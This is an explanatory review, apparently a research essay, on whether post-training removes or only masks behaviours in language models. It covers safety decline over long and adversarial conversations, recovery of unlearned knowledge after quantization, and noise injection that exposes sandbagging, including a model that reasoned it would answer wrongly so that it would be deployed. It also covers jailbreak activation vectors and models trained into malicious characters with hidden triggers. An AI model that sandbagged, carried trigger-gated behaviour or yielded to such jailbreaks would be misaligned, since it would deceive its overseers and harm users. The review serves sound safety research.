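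Across 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measuring point and then declined slightly, whereas fatigue should have produced a gap that grew over the hours. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect. An early shift that any real work can produce looks more like a change of register, as when a colleague becomes more casual after ten minutes of working together.

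This qualifies Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in character. Lu and colleagues measured replies about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main judge's scores gave an average gap of only 0.165 points across all 57 sessions, and five judges from different developers disagreed about whether the gap was positive or negative. Most of the 23 models compared had to continue a session that a Claude model had written, so they may have been copying its style.

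Earlier messages have a larger effect in conversations with people in distress. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They gave each model part of an original conversation and scored its next reply, without adding that reply to the context. When they added 350 earlier messages to the context, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

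Consistency with earlier replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, explains at most part of the models' behaviour. After Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the behaviour had already occurred, a further 100 messages still made models about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm and about 4 points more likely to encourage a delusion. Flattery and active help with harm did not change reliably. The added messages also contained more of the user's story, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

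Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, provide the strongest evidence against general fatigue as the explanation. They wrote the user's side of a conversation with GPT-5 in which a fictional man becomes convinced that reality is a simulation. They then gave five other models the same twelve test messages after 0, 50 or all 116 turns of that conversation. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on risk and, separately, on safety.

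GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5 also became safer, although its score worsened slightly between 50 and 116 turns. Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start.

The long conversation strengthened control in two of the five models, which should not happen if long conversations wear control down. Nicholls and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model uses the history. GPT-4o adopted the man's beliefs as a shared framework, while GPT-5.2 treated the same statements as signs of illness and sometimes apologised for earlier replies it had not written. The study used only one history and, with few exceptions, one reply per test message, but the differences between the models are large.

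The apologies also show that consistency has limits, because GPT-5.2 contradicted dozens of replies that appeared in the context as its own. Consistency can also favour safety: *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a case in which a model that had once urged a user to seek help kept doing so, more forcefully as the user's delusion grew.

### What OpenAI has reported

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT at first refers a suicidal user to a crisis line but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. Only the context changes during a conversation, although "degrade" suggests that the training itself wears off.

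OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A further update followed in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

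The announcement gives no absolute rates, but the share of intended responses in the self-harm tests grew by half, so it can't have started above two-thirds. At least a third of the replies must therefore have missed the intended response before the update. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower, and the result doesn't contradict the earlier 95%.

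The update trained ChatGPT to connect a late request with warning signs from earlier in the conversation. This suggests the model had been failing to use information still in its context, which is closer to a lapse than to a change of character. A longer history can also help a model that has learned to use it, as it did in the study by Nicholls and colleagues.

### A user who keeps asking

The steepest declines appear when a user pursues the same harmful aim throughout. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up. The table shows the share of replies at each depth that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled safe. Depth counts the messages from both sides after the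 initial request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

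For depth 11, the researchers generated two continuations of every message and scored all the replies in the resulting tree, repeating this ten times for each model and request. For depth 101, they sampled 2,500 separate conversations per model and request. Each figure is the rate at a single depth, so it doesn't rise just because the model has had more chances to fail, as the totals in PropensityBench could.

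Length alone is an unlikely cause, so something in the content of the conversation must matter. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, long stretches of book text barely affected GPT-OSS-20B's safety on plainly stated requests, though the experiments used a narrower definition of an unsafe answer.

Growing aggression from the user doesn't fully explain the change either. As the conversations went on, the classifier judged more of the user's messages to be safe, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on the message before it, the replies should have become safer again. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that earlier concessions make later ones more likely. They caution that a mild follow-up question can still pursue the original aim, as when a user asks "And after that?" in the middle of instructions for a weapon.

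Salmani and Lewis's results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' claim that the latest message matters most, but the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured how much a reply resembled the default assistant, while Salmani and Lewis measured whether it was safe. A model could keep its usual helpful tone while explaining something it should have refused. The users also behaved differently. The user in the broker conversation moved on to an innocent subject, while the user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment never did.

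A simple calculation shows that consistency could produce most of this decline without any fatigue. Let S be the share of safe replies at one turn, p the chance that a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one, and q the chance that an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one. The share at the next turn is

S_next = (1 − p) × S + q × (1 − S)

Suppose that p is always 15% and q is always 7%, so that a model rarely returns to safe replies once it has given in. If 96% of first replies are safe, as in the table on average, the share of safe replies falls to 50% by the sixth reply and levels off at 32%. The table's averages are 49% at depth 11 and about 30% at depth 101. This example shows that safety can fall for a long time even if the model is no easier to persuade at the fiftieth reply than at the second. The match with the table isn't evidence for this mechanism, because I chose the rates to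 fit.

If fatigue were the cause, p itself should rise as the conversation goes on. The recorded conversations could settle this by showing how often models that have refused at every turn so far give an unsafe reply next. Fatigue would make that reply more likely at depth 81 than at depth 11, while consistency alone would leave the chance unchanged. The experiment has only two requests, one classifier and an unusually stubborn user, and it doesn't test a harmful request made once, after a hundred harmless messages. Adding that test, and replacing the model's earlier concessions with refusals in some copies of the conversation, would separate the effect of a long exchange from the effect of having already given in.

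## Does training remove a behaviour or cover it?

When a model shows a behaviour it was trained to avoid during a long conversation, the conversation itself may have produced that behaviour, so this is poor evidence of what post-training left in the weights. Researchers can test the weights without a clever prompt, either by training the model further and measuring how quickly its behaviour changes or by randomly perturbing the weights.

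When training suppresses a behaviour, it matters whether knowledge, ability or a tendency survives. If the behaviour is giving instructions for making a poison, knowledge means the relevant facts, ability means being able to turn them into usable instructions, and a tendency means being ready to write those instructions when asked. Knowledge and ability can persist without the tendency. Psychologists use cognitive load to draw conclusions about tendencies, whereas most experiments on models measure knowledge or ability.

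### Savings

In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and counted how many repetitions he needed to learn them again. He called the reduction savings:

savings = (cost of first learning − cost of relearning) / cost of first learning

If a list takes 20 repetitions to learn the first time and 12 the second, the savings are 40%. Some of the first learning must have remained, even if the learner could no longer recite any of the list.

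With a neural network, one can measure relearning in training steps instead of repetitions. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes a network that learned one visual task after another and was retrained on the old ones each time. It needed steadily less effort to regain an old task with every round, but most of the later tasks also became easier to learn the first time. A network that is getting better at learning in general will relearn an old task quickly even if no trace of it remains. The measurement therefore needs a control, which is a matched behaviour that the network never learned. Only the difference between the speed of relearning the old behaviour and the speed of learning the control counts as evidence that the old behaviour persisted.

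Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such a control for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium, and trained copies of the model differently on each one. One copy learned the fact. Another saw both names just as often but never together. A third learned a wrong element for Myrorak, to check whether practice at answering the question was enough. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 unrelated facts, which made them partly forget the old ones, and retaught them the true answers.

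Savings were the gain in the log odds of the right answer, out of eight possible answers, for a fact the model had once learned, minus the gain for its control. Averaged over the early steps of relearning, savings were 0.177, meaning the odds grew by about 19% more. All three training runs showed the effect. The copies that had practised the question with a wrong answer had no advantage over the control (−0.002). In a rougher comparison, facts the model had never seen took just under four steps to teach, and facts it had once learned took about 0.7 fewer steps, or 18% less.

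The forgetting was only partial, so the once-learned facts had a slight head start in relearning. Zhou adjusted for this and still found savings. A harsher treatment nearly closed the gap between the copies, but only by reducing both to guessing and severely damaging the model's predictions of ordinary text. Savings were about as large at checkpoints where the model had forgotten more as at those where it had forgotten less, so a model's answers are a poor guide to how much it has retained. These results concern knowledge rather than behaviour, and the model forgot that knowledge because it learned other facts, not because it was trained to withhold it.

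### Hidden facts and eroded facts

Savings suggest that something remains, but they don't show why the model can't use it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for one kind of forgetting in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on the biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, and then on new people whose facts overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw group A again, and then slowly declined for good.

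To explain this, they built a very simple memory in which the key to each fact has a part μ that all facts share and a part e of its own:

key = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

Let h be the model's internal representation of an old fact and δ the average error signal from the new facts. Early in the new training, h changes at a rate of roughly

dh/dt = −α × δ

The right side is the same for every old fact, so the old facts all move together and keep their relative positions.

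An invented example shows why such a shift hides a fact without destroying it. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5, a wrong answer of the same type scores 3, and the best answer of the new type scores 2. A shared shift adds 4 to every answer of the new type, so the best of them scores 6 and the model gives that one. The old answers are still in the right order, so subtracting the 4 makes the right answer score highest again. If training lowers the right answer itself from 5 to 2.5, subtracting the shift doesn't recover it, because the wrong answer still scores 3.

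Palit and colleagues found both kinds of damage. The shared shift caused the collapse, and removing it restored most of the lost recall in the simple memory. Further training later removed the shift without intervention. The network rescales its representations to a fixed length, so a large shared part shrinks the part specific to each fact, including the new facts being learned. Meanwhile, changes to individual facts slowly accumulated and caused the lasting loss. Which kind dominates depends on the new training data. Refusal, which Arditi and colleagues could switch off by erasing one direction, looks more like a shared shift than a separate correction to every harmful answer, but the biography results aren't enough to confirm that.

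### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Research from 2023 and 2024 mostly concluded that fine-tuning (any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) changes little inside the model. Jain and colleagues (2023) studied small models on tasks whose workings they could inspect. They found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that more training could quickly revive the abilities it covered. In 2024 they studied safety training and, according to Shahani and Scheutz's *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), found small, localised clusters of activations that separated safe from unsafe requests, while most of the pretrained representations were unchanged.

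Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, affects toxic language. They found that the parts of the network that promote toxic text were still there, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. Qi and colleagues argued in the same year that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They found that a safety-trained model's predictions differ much less from those of its pretrained version after those tokens.

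Jain and Lee mainly measured ability. Qi's comparison comes closer to tendency because it measures what the model is likely to write next, though only once a reply is under way. None of this work shows that a small change to the network is superficial, since a small change can have a large effect on what the model does.

Safety training can also weaken without any harmful examples. Shahani and Scheutz cite a finding that fine-tuning on harmless tasks reduced safety by 15% to 30%. Harmless questions with helpful answers can teach compliance, much as they may in a many-shot prompt, so the reduction need not mean that an old tendency came back because the safety training wasn't kept up.

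### Elasticity

If training only covers a tendency, a model should return to it more easily than it left. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, calls this elasticity. They compared copies of a model from successive stages of training. In every model and dataset they tried, training a later copy on the earlier stage's data produced a smaller prediction error than training an earlier copy on the later stage's data. They attribute this to the amount of text, since pretraining uses far more than any later stage.

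Their theory predicts that the further safety training has moved a model from its pretrained state, the faster the model will revert under training in the opposite direction, according to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). In their experiments, models with more safety training started out safer but deteriorated faster, and larger models initially deteriorated faster than smaller ones.

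*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar test on pretrained models that had been trained only briefly to follow instructions. The researchers trained them towards one behaviour for varying numbers of steps, then reversed the training. All the models returned rapidly to their starting level, however long the first phase had lasted. If each training step entrenched the new behaviour further, a longer first phase should have taken longer to reverse. But the first phase may have reached its full effect early, so that the later steps added little to reverse.

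These experiments measure tendency, so they are more relevant to the question of load than the work on facts. Unlike a load, however, reversed training shows the model examples of the behaviour that then appears. The experiments also lack the control that Zhou used. A similar control here would train the same model towards a third behaviour that it never had, about as far from its present behaviour as the original is. The model would have to return to the original faster than it learned the third to show a pull towards the original. Savings should also work in the other direction, so a model that has lost its safety training may regain it quickly. A fast return to either behaviour therefore wouldn't show which one is the model's real behaviour.

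### Unlearning and rounding

Some developers try to remove knowledge deliberately through machine unlearning, which is further training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearned models after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision and is routinely used to save memory. One unlearning method left a model with 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books, but after quantization it had about 89%.

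*QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can happen. Rounding to N bits allows each weight only 2^N or so different values, spaced

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

apart. With weights between −1 and 1 and four bits, Δ is 0.125. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.26 to 0.29, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With eight bits the steps are sixteen times finer, so the two values stay distinct. Many unlearning methods change the weights so little that the rounded model is nearly the same as a rounded copy of the original.

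Rounding a model's weights can't add the text of a book, so any text that reappears after rounding must have been in the weights all along. This is better evidence that the knowledge survived training than any fast relearning. But rounding is a weak analogue of cognitive load, because it erases the newer training, whereas a person under load still has the newer attitude and lacks the capacity to use it.

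Other methods hold up better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either eight or four bits, although four bits made the models somewhat worse in general. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) makes a similar claim for its own method, but its figures are more mixed. At four bits, the model's score for knowledge of the supposedly forgotten books fell by 5.4 points to 25.5, but its score for forgotten news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. A method that passes this test has moved the weights by more than a rounding error, but the knowledge may still be there, because a large change can also hide knowledge without removing it.

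### Models that never learned the material

The natural standard for removal is a model that never had the material. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) judges unlearning partly by how long a model takes to relearn the data, and treats a model retrained without the data as the ideal. Most methods probably don't meet that standard. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) examined whether smooth paths through the space of possible weights connect different models without a loss of performance along the way. They conclude that most approximate unlearning works by a different mechanism from retraining.

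Training a model to behave as if it never had a capability isn't enough to remove the capability either. As Zhou notes, Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a capable model to match the behaviour of one that had never learned the capability, and it still regained the capability faster than the other model learned it. This is evidence about ability, and the studies of fine-tuning as a thin layer lacked this comparison with a model that never had the capability.

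Filtering the pretraining data produces such a comparison model directly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data gives models safeguards that resist tampering. If later training restores a behaviour quickly in an ordinary model but slowly in a filtered one, most of the speed must come from what the ordinary model had kept.

Filtering dangerous facts out of pretraining data can't show whether a model tends to share them, because a model that doesn't know how to make a poison can't give instructions for it. To study the tendency, researchers would have to keep the facts and filter out examples of people readily passing them on. They would then give this model and an unfiltered one the same safety training, followed by the same neutral disturbance. If the tendency came from pretraining, it should return only in the unfiltered model. Such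 a filter would be hard to build because text about crime overlaps so much with text by people willing to help with it.

### Noise in the weights

Random noise is the most neutral disturbance because it contains no information about any behaviour. Adding it to a model is more like giving a person alcohol than asking them to remember an eight-digit number, since it impairs the system itself instead of giving it another task. In the research that Fazio and Olson reviewed, alcohol weakened inhibition but not automatic associations. If a trained restriction is more easily damaged than the behaviour it restrains, noise should likewise weaken the restriction but not the behaviour.

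The main experiments concern sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, so the suppressed behaviour is competence. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) made models underperform in different ways. They instructed some to answer wrongly, while others had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, was told to do its best but came across a developer's note saying it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic.

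They added random noise to the weights at a hundred strengths, repeated this with five samples of noise, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The table shows this improvement ratio for some of the models, with and without the reason to underperform.

| Model | Reason to underperform | Test | Ratio without it | Ratio with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | Instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
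| Mistral-7B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Training, no password given | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Training, no password given | Mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Developer's note | Mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio can mislead because its possible range depends on the starting score. A model that normally scores 80% can't exceed 1.25, while one that starts near zero can reach almost any value. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means it must have started below 10%, since no score exceeds 100%. Guessing on a test with four options gives 25%, so noise that only made the model forget the instruction and guess would have raised its score at least two and a half times. If it had started at 2.4%, guessing would account for the whole ratio.

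Mistral Large is a more convincing case because its test was not multiple choice. It solved two-thirds of 30 problems without noise, and two of the 500 noisy versions solved all 30. If the true success rate had stayed at two-thirds, the chance of any version solving all 30 would be below 0.3%. The two versions also didn't mention the note in their reasoning, whereas the undisturbed model wrote that it would answer wrongly to be deployed. Noise may therefore have removed the motive by making the model overlook the note, rather than weakened its control.

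An undated online post, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, reproduces the effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 350 mathematics problems, though with only some of ten samples of noise. The model usually underperformed by guessing instead of working through the problem, and its scores under noise closely tracked how often it did this. So the noise only had to change whether the model began its answer with working or a guess, which fits Qi's view that trained restraint depends heavily on the first few tokens.

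### Where the noise test fails

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) offers a theory of why noise might expose a hidden ability before destroying it. Concealment depends on a trigger and on a link from that trigger to the worse answer. If these break under less noise than the ability does, there is a range of noise in which the model still has the ability and no longer conceals it. The theory assumes that concealment breaks first, which an experiment has to establish.

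*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a game in which one team trained models to underperform on certain tests, with a password that restored their performance, and another team tried to identify them. When the researchers tried adding noise to the models after the game, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was underperforming and 1.04 where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to be useful. Models that had only been instructed to underperform typically reached a ratio of about 2.

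The password proved that the ability was still there, even though noise failed to reveal it. So when noise doesn't bring a behaviour back, we can't conclude that training removed it. If training has spread a restriction through the weights, noise may not break the restriction before it breaks the ability underneath.

Taylor and colleagues had more success with further training. Training on a single worked example of the test restored the performance of every underperforming model, but it also raised some honest models' scores by about ten percentage points. One underperforming model, Oak, gained 35 points on a test where the password raised its score by only 13. More than half of Oak's improvement therefore came from something other than the ability it had been hiding, which shows why fast relearning needs a control.

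Noise also meets the five tests for an analogue of load less well than its neutrality suggests. Choosing the best of 500 noisy versions by their scores is a crude form of training, because the selection uses information about the right answers. Noise fixed in advance would avoid this. More noise also doesn't reliably produce a larger effect. In the online replication, a small amount sometimes lowered an underperforming model's score, while more of the same noise raised it. None of these teams tried restoring the original weights partway through a conversation, which would test whether the effect ends when the noise is removed.

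### Noise and refusal

Tests of refusal come closer to the behaviour that post-training is meant to suppress. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of four open models in random directions and introduced the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights where a model stays about as safe as before. Outside this region, safety fails abruptly. General ability declines more gradually, so there may be a range of distances at which control has failed but the model is still competent. Load should produce this pattern, and the sudden failure is compatible with a limited reserve of control.

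Shahani and Scheutz added noise to the activations instead of the weights and found that harmful output rose in most of the models they tested, by up to 27%. They also say that reasoning stayed largely intact, but their evidence comes from a different model, which already gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests without noise. That model solved about 4 of 15 competition problems without noise, roughly as many with a little noise, and only about 1 with the most noise. Since they didn't compare refusal and reasoning in the same model, their results don't show that refusal failed before reasoning did.

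Their claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection also goes beyond the experiment. They trained a small model on school mathematics for different lengths of time and found that all versions did about equally badly under heavy noise. This result concerns how well a trained skill survives noise, so it is still open whether longer safety training would survive better.

Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5 went straight from coherent refusals to gibberish or silence as the noise increased, without first giving harmful answers. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that its developers embedded refusal more deeply through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, but they didn't test this. Other training has also changed more than outward behaviour. Heavy further training in Arora's small models reduced their knowledge of the earlier processes, and Ackerman and Panickssery's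 training changed how strongly a model responded to harmful examples.

Even when noise makes a chat model give harmful answers, they may not be the answers it would have given before chat training. A model that has lost its refusals is still trained to be helpful, so it may be giving a harmful answer because the user asked for one. Unless we compare its answers with the pretrained version's, they show only that the model can still produce harmful answers and that it failed to refuse. We would see the same result if the model had never had a tendency of its own to do harm.

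## Does a successful jailbreak show that the old disposition is intact?

A model that gives harmful help after a jailbreak was able to give it. Whether it also had a standing tendency to do so, which training had hidden but not removed, is a question about dispositions. Philosophers use this word for properties such as fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever strikes it. They have described cases in which striking a glass gives the wrong answer about whether it was fragile, and jailbreaks can mislead in similar ways.

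### Masks, finks and mimics

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis sets out the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, which many philosophers once accepted. It holds that something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if struck. On this analysis, a model that refuses a harmful request is not disposed to fulfil it, and a model that complies with a jailbreak is disposed to comply with that jailbreak.

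The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample. The first is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. It wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Johnston called the packing a mask. Bird raised the same problem with the example of an antidote. In his version, as *Teleological Dispositions* recounts it, a poison that someone has swallowed is disposed to kill even if they can still take an antidote that stops it.

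Martin's example is a device attached to a dead electrical wire. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. Anyone who tests the wire finds a current, although the wire is dead whenever nobody is testing it. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and philosophers now use "fink" for anything that adds or removes a disposition at the moment it is tested.

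With a mimic, the expected response occurs even though the thing never has the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck even though it isn't fragile.

If refusal training leaves an old tendency in place and blocks its expression, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking, then refusal is a mask and a jailbreak removes it. If the prompt causes the harmful answer, as the man causes the damage when he tears up the dish, then the jailbreak only mimics the old tendency. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't add a disposition that depends on the weights alone. Retraining does change them, so finks are a better match for the retraining experiments, in which examples of a behaviour can create the tendency that the experimenter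 then detects.

Lewis also describes a glass that is fragile because of one property, loses that property when struck, and at once gains another that makes it fragile too. The glass breaks, but its breaking doesn't manifest the fragility it had before. Similarly, a model might have kept an old tendency to continue criminal text but answer a jailbreak for an unrelated reason, such as its training to follow instructions. The jailbreak would then be no evidence that the old tendency is intact.

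### Can a model mask its own tendency?

The packing around a fragile glass is separate from the glass, whereas a model's refusals and its harmful answers come from the same weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own disposition. Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts masks should accept internal ones. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it safely while the skin is intact, and removing the skin exposes poison that was already there.

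In a debate about what it is to follow a rule, some philosophers similarly proposed that a person who makes mistakes still has a disposition to follow the rule, which the person's other dispositions mask. Handfield and Bird reject this proposal in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person, so they can't count as mere interference. By the same reasoning, a model with well-trained refusals would have no masked disposition to do harm, because refusing would be part of what it is disposed to do.

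Lewis's argument for masks and finks in ordinary objects doesn't settle whether the old disposition is intact. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over one glass, ready to make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is just as fragile as they are. The same reasoning applies to a chat product with a separate filter in front of the model, because the same weights would answer without it. But a safety-trained model isn't a duplicate of its pretrained version, so the two may have different dispositions.

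Manley and Wasserman avoid the argument about masks by treating dispositions as a matter of degree. They say something is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases where someone strikes it. A packed glass is fragile because it would break in most of those cases, and a steel bar isn't, although it could break in unusual ones. This account suits language models because their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

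The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is difficult to decide how to count the cases. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 90% of adversarial ones. Its overall rate is about 1% if adversarial conversations make up 1% of the total, and about 45% if they make up half. A developer interested in ordinary use and a researcher interested in attacks could therefore disagree about the model's disposition even if they agree about how it behaves in both kinds of conversation.

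### Restraint removed from an old tendency

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) give the best evidence that different jailbreaks remove the same restraint. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they compared the model's activations for the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They called the average difference a jailbreak vector.

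The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, even when the prompts had little in common. Ball and her co-workers then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations. Whichever vector they used, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, and usually fewer than 5%. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size, between 57% and 71% still worked. They also added the vectors to the models' activations on harmful requests that had no jailbreak. The models complied between 27% and 93% of the time, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

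Quite different prompts thus have an effect in common. Removing the same mask would explain this, but the prompts may simply weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so subtracting a jailbreak vector might restore refusal no matter why the model had complied.

A chat model whose refusals have been removed may also answer only because later training taught it to be helpful, so its answer doesn't show that the old disposition is intact. By contrast, when a glass breaks without its packing, it breaks because of its own structure.

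### Ability plus obedience

On a more modest reading, the model never had a tendency of its own to do harm. It kept the ability to help with crimes, and it learned in post-training to do what users ask. A jailbreak only has to make the model treat the harmful request like any other request. Wei and colleagues' jailbreaks worked this way, by creating conflicts between following instructions and refusing harm.

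*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. The researchers trained copies of two chat models on replies to everyday questions, such as ones about health. The replies came from an assistant playing a character who was malicious, servile or prone to making things up. The researchers then asked the trained copies for help with 100 malicious tasks, using prompts that suited the character, and counted only usable help as a success.

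| Model | Malicious character | Servile character | Fabricating character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained into the character | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained into the character | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The servile copies had learned to flatter and agree. Nobody had trained them to wish anyone harm, but they still gave usable help with about half of the malicious tasks. Someone who saw only these answers might wrongly infer that they came from a malicious tendency.

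The results for the fabricating character are harder to believe. A model trained to invent facts is unlikely to give working instructions, so the language model that judged the answers may have accepted invented ones as usable. The work on harmless fine-tuning suggests that further training of any kind can also weaken refusal. But weakened refusal can't fully explain the results, because the researchers also trained copies to adopt a character only when the prompt contained a trigger. Those copies gave usable help 44% to 95% of the time with the trigger and a suitable prompt, and refused 92% to 97% of the time without the trigger.

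Ball and colleagues computed a direction for helpfulness in the activations of one model, Vicuna 13B, to look for signs of obedience. The helpfulness signal rose as the harmfulness signal fell. They couldn't tell whether the jailbreaks had strengthened the model's tendency to help or weakened its tendency to avoid harm, and they call these experiments preliminary.

### A role that the prompt created

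Many jailbreaks give the model a character to play. A language model continues text, so if the text introduces a ruthless adviser, the likely continuation is ruthless advice. The prompt would then produce the answer without showing that the old disposition is intact, just as a styrofoam dish isn't shown to be fragile if someone who hates styrofoam hears it being struck and tears it apart. Similarly, an actor who plays a murderer convincingly shows talent and some knowledge of murderers, but we don't conclude that the part released a suppressed urge to kill.

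In Lu and colleagues' experiments on the Assistant Axis, adding a harmful persona to a request made harmful answers far more common, but the same models could also play angels. Answering as a villain therefore doesn't show that a model is a villain underneath, since the same reasoning would make it an angel whenever it played one.

This argument has a limit, because some roles might be much easier for a model to take on than others. The study by Su, Zhou and colleagues shows that a suggestive prompt isn't always enough. Their prompts hardly ever worked on the original models but worked most of the time on copies that had already learned the character. We know the prompts brought out something already present in those copies, because the researchers had trained them on the character beforehand.

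They also tried to observe the character inside Qwen2.5-14B, using a direction in its activations that tracks how malicious its replies are. Successful jailbreaks moved the activations far along this direction, while direct malicious requests that failed left them near their usual position. However, they averaged the measurement over the model's own reply, and a malicious reply would differ from a refusal in this way whatever had caused them. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

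The content of the answers can help distinguish a convincing performance from an empty one. Su, Zhou and colleagues compared their method with older ways of training a model to comply whenever a trigger appears. Models trained in the older ways responded to the trigger with an eager opening but typically gave no usable details, and their success rate on the strict measure was 0%.

Ball and colleagues ran into the same problem. Automatic judges rated one type of jailbreak as successful on Qwen1.5 14B in 85% of cases. The researchers read the replies and found that the model had often only repeated the harmful question, so they left this type out of the analysis. A high success rate can therefore come largely from replies that only look like compliance.

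An empty answer doesn't prove mimicry either, because the model may lack the knowledge, or the prompt's unusual format may have made the task harder. A fair test compares the answer with what the same model, or its pretrained version, can write when nothing restrains it. If the jailbreak only removed a restraint, the answer should be about as good.

### Harm that the model didn't recognise

A jailbreak may also work because the model no longer recognizes the request as harmful. It would then treat the request like any other, and its tendency to refuse harmful requests could be fully intact. In that case, the jailbreak's success would reflect a failure of recognition and would not be evidence that the suppressed disposition survives.

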